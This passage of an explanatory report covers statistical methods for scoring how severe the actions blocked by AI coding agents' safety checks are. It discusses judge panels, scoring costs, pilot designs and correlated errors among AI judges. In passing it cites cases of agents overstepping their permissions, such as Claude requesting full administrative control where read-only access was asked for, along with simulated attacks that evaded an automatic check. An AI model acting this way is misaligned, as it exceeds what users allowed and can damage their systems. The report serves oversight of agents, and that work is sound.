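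Research on preventable hospital deaths has the same problem. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) found that when three physicians review each death and the majority decides whether it was preventable, the estimated rate of preventable deaths can be 50% to 100% higher than under a reliable measure, such as 50 reviewers per death. They expect substantial overestimates whenever the true rate is below about 20% and the ratings have low or moderate reliability.

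Hayward and colleagues also point out that statistical corrections can give much better estimates without many more reviews. The simplest correction uses the false-alarm rate (the share of minor actions that judges call severe) and the detection rate (the share of severe actions that they call severe):

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For one judge in the example, this gives (0.063 − 0.051) / (0.66 − 0.051), or 2%, which is correct. But the company has to know the false-alarm rate precisely. If it assumed 4% instead of 5.1%, the corrected figure would be nearly 4%, and if it assumed 6%, the figure would be below 1%. With four judges, doubling the assumed false-alarm rate from 0.05% to 0.1% changes the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The correction is therefore most reliable when the panel is already good, and a company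 with one score per action should publish a range instead of a single number.

### Averages over many actions

A company may want the average severity of its blocked actions, for example to track whether its agents are attempting worse things. Random errors in individual scores largely cancel in an average, so it doesn't need several judges per action. The variance of the average is

Vc/cases + Vj/judges + Vr/ratings

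where "ratings" is the total number of scores. The first term is the luck of which actions ended up in the sample, and it disappears if the company scores every blocked action it cares about. The table compares four ways of collecting 600 scores.

| Design | Vc/cases | Vj/judges | Vr/ratings | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge scores 600 actions | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.01 |
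| Three judges all score the same 200 actions | 0.030 | 0.333 | 0.008 | 0.61 |
| 12 judges score 50 different actions each | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.008 | 0.32 |
| 60 judges score 10 different actions each | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.19 |

All four designs take about the same amount of scoring time, though training 60 judges would take much longer than training one.

Almost all of the error in the first row comes from the judge's stringency. If the one judge scored 6,000 actions instead of 600, the standard error would fall only from 1.01 to 1.00. A judge who scores every action a point too high produces an average that is a point too high, however many actions are scored.

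Experimental psychologists face the same limit when they have a sample of people respond to a sample of pictures or words. According to *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, recruiting ever more participants usually can't make such an experiment certain to detect an effect, because the choice of stimuli still adds error. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, also says that adding test questions doesn't help if the problem is that raters disagree.

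In Anand's study of MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, two AI judges with 30 questions matched the reliability of one judge with 77, at 0.75. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of questions. This limit arose because judges favoured different AI systems, not because some were stricter overall, but both causes enter the calculation in the same way. When Anand considered only the six current models in the judging pool, however, a single judge could reach 0.80 on three of the four sets of questions.

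Research on labelling data for AI also tends to favour spreading scores over many cases when the aim is broad coverage. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), a simulation with a fixed labelling budget, spreading labels evenly beat concentrating them on fewer items at all 15 budget levels. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports a similar result for checking whether a model matches the majority of human raters, but also reports that capturing the full range of opinion on each item often takes more than ten raters. The two results don't conflict because they concern different aims, and the second is closer to deciding about a single blocked action.

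An analysis can't detect stringency unless it tracks who gave which score. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined safety ratings of chatbot conversations. When the researchers accounted for each rater's behaviour across conversations, the best number of raters by one measure rose from 40 to 100.

Spreading the work over 12 judges helps only if the company assigns actions at random. If the database engineers score all the database deletions, nobody can tell whether the deletions are more severe or the engineers are stricter. All the judges should also score the same few dozen actions, because with one score per action the company can't separate real differences in severity from noise.

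Stringency matters much less when a company compares two versions of an agent and uses the same judges for both. With 300 actions from each version, mixed together so that the judges don't know which is which, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of 0.27 points. The standard error would be 1.44 points if one judge scored the old version and another scored the new one.

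### The cost in hours

Four judges scoring 1,000 blocked actions produce 4,000 scores. Assunção-Costa and colleagues' judges took 45 seconds per score, and at that pace the work would take 50 hours in total. Those judges read a sentence or two about each error, whereas someone judging an agent's action may have to read a conversation and some code. At five minutes per score, the total would be 333 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work for each judge.

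A company can avoid much of this without changing any verdict. For the mean of four scores to reach 7, they must add up to at least 28. If the first two add up to less than 8, even two tens couldn't bring the total to 28, so the other two judges can skip the action. If the first three add up to less than 18, the fourth judge can skip it. In the example with 980 minor and 20 severe actions, about 704 actions would need only two scores, 261 would need three, and 35 would need all four.

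Grouping near-duplicates saves even more. The table assumes the Brazilian ratio of three errors to one case.

| Method | Scores | Hours at 45 seconds | Hours at five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four judges score everything | 4,000 | 50 | 333 |
| Stop when the verdict is settled | 2,330 | 29 | 194 |
| Group duplicates | 1,330 | 17 | 111 |
| Both | 780 | 10 | 65 |

Grouping cases is riskier for agents than for drugs. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe an automatic check for Cursor's coding agent. They note that a script's contents can determine whether a command to run it is safe, so their check can open the file before deciding. Two identical commands therefore belong in the same group only if they would have acted on the same kind of target with the same permission from the user. Grouping is safer when an agent tries the same blocked command five times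 in one session.

Stopping early also makes the overall average too low if the company averages all the scores it has for each action. Some actions stop after two scores that were low by chance, with no later scores to balance them. The company can avoid this bias by averaging only the first two scores for every action.

Having one person screen every action and send only the apparently severe ones to a panel saves work, but the panel can then correct only the screener's false alarms, because it never sees the severe actions that the screener missed. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, studied this arrangement. For example, a local doctor first decides whether a patient had a heart attack, and central experts review only the suspected events. They advise against it unless the first reviewer forwards everything except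 definite non-events.

With the example components, a single screener who passes on only actions they score 7 or more would miss 34% of actions with a true score of 8. A panel of three other judges would then reject 24% of the rest, so the company would identify only half of these severe actions. Four judges who scored every action would identify 79%.

### A pilot study

A company could replace the invented components with its own in about 75 hours of scoring.

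1. Draw 60 blocked actions at random from recent work, with no more than one from any session. Anthropic's check can block up to 20 actions in a session before it hands approvals back to the user, so one confused session could otherwise supply a large part of the sample.
2. Write up each action with the same information: the command, what the user asked for, what the command would have affected, and whether a backup existed.
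3. Have 12 people score all 60 actions alone, each in a different random order so that tiredness doesn't affect the same actions every time. They should be the kind of people who will do the job later.
4. Estimate Vc, Vj and Vr by analysis of variance, and put them into the formula for the purpose the company has in mind.
5. After a month, have the same people score 15 of the actions again without seeing their earlier answers.

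At five minutes a score, the first round takes 60 hours and the second 15.

If the true components were those of the example, the pilot would estimate Vr to within about 4.5 to 5.6 and Vc to within about 4 to 9. The estimate for stringency, Vj, would be much less certain, with a range of about 0.5 to 3. These estimates are precise enough for decisions about single actions, where the standard error of a panel of four would be between about 1.1 and 1.5 points. The uncertainty in Vj matters more for averages over many actions, where stringency is the main source of error, so a company that wants such averages should recruit more judges and give each of them fewer actions.

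Sixty random actions will probably include very few severe ones. Gomes and McPeak had this problem when they tested Cursor's check on about 12 hours of their developers' sessions, reduced to 6,122 labelled rows. The worst cases were too rare in normal use, so they invented examples in which an agent read secrets or touched production data. A company could add 20 such examples to its pilot to see whether judges recognise them, but it should leave them out when estimating Vc because they would inflate the estimate.

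The second round would show whether the judges had become stricter or more lenient over the month. Brennan cautions that such drift is easily confused with the effects of replacing judges or slightly changing the instructions, so both rounds should use the same judges and instructions. If 2 of the 5 units of remainder are passing variation, the average change across 12 judges and 15 actions would have a standard error of about 0.15 points, so a general drift of half a point would be easy to see.

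Large disagreements in the first round are also worth reading one by one. When Cursor's check allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times, Gomes and McPeak usually found that their instructions were unclear. If half the judges score a blocked action 2 and the other half score it 9, they may likewise be missing a rule, such as one on whether permission to "tidy up" covers a shared server. Writing that rule costs less than hiring more judges to average out the disagreement.

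Better instructions can also save a lot of scoring later. On the same MT-Bench questions, Anand replaced a general scoring guide with the benchmark's own instructions, 1 to 10 scale and reference answers, and the number of AI judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to three. The effect may be smaller with human judges, but a company could test two sets of instructions in its pilot by giving each to half of the judges.

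### When more judges don't help

The calculations so far assume that judges make their mistakes independently. Software engineers who trained on the same tools may all overlook the same danger, and AI judges are known to share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The number of independent judges that such a panel is worth is

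n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a stronger effect in nine AI models from seven families. When judging how sentences relate to one another, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. A company that hopes to avoid 333 hours of human work by polling ten models should therefore not count them as ten independent judges.

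If human judges' errors had the same correlation of 0.21, a panel of four would be about as reliable as 2.5 independent judges. The chance that the panel would call an action severe when its true score is 3 would then be about 0.5%, ten times the earlier figure. The pilot can't be used to detect this correlation, because shared mistakes are counted in Vc. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. For agents, these could be commands that engineers have run on a copy of the system, or harmful actions that no safeguard stopped.

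Adding judges can't correct mistakes caused by missing context, so it is usually better to improve the case description. After the safety company Apollo Research ran a round of simulated attacks, Anthropic's main change was to give its automatic check more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. The share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. A human judge needs the same facts, since sending code to a private repository may be routine and sending it to a public one may be a leak.

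With the example components, if fuller descriptions reduced Vr from 5 to 3, three judges would have a standard error of 1.15 points, slightly better than the 1.22 of four judges with the shorter descriptions. At five minutes a score, dropping the fourth judge would free roughly five minutes per action for collecting the facts.

Some actions need a specialist to judge their severity. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Someone who doesn't know that cloud system might mistake this for a routine permission change and score it 3. If three judges on a panel of four do that and the one expert scores it 9, the mean is 4.5, which is much closer to the score from the judges who didn't understand the action.

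Panels made up only of specialists have a different problem, because each type of action is scored by different judges, some stricter than others. For clinical trials in which nobody knows whether local or central reviewers are more accurate, Kahan and colleagues suggest a compromise of one local reviewer and two central ones. A company could combine an engineer from the team whose system was at risk with two or three judges who score every type of action. The engineer may give higher scores than the other judges do. In trials of bowel disease treatments, local doctors tend to rate the disease as more severe than central reviewers do, perhaps because they know how ill the patient feels.

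Averaging is least suitable for rare catastrophes. One judge might give an action 10 because the agent was about to erase the disk that held the backups, while the other three miss this and give it 3. The mean of 4.75 then hides the most important thing anyone noticed. Instead of averaging, US drug-trial rules count an adverse event as serious if either the investigator or the sponsor considers it serious (*IND safety reporting* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations).

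A company could similarly investigate any action that at least one judge scores 9 or more. With four judges, this would catch about 94% of actions with a true score of 9, whereas requiring a mean of at least 9 would catch half. It would also produce false alarms. In the example of 1,000 actions, it would flag about 28 of the minor ones, along with 16 of the 20 severe ones. Investigating these 44 actions for 15 minutes each would take 11 hours, which seems worthwhile if one of them would have destroyed a customer database. The company should keep these investigations separate from its count of severe actions, because classifying actions by their highest score would inflate the count.

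The early-stopping rule fits with this, since any action with a score of 8 or more among its first two stays under review. But it means fewer people look at each action. If only one judge in four would spot a hidden danger, four judges have a 68% chance of including someone who does, compared with 44% for two. For agents with access to systems where one mistake could be disastrous, the company may prefer to pay for all four judges.
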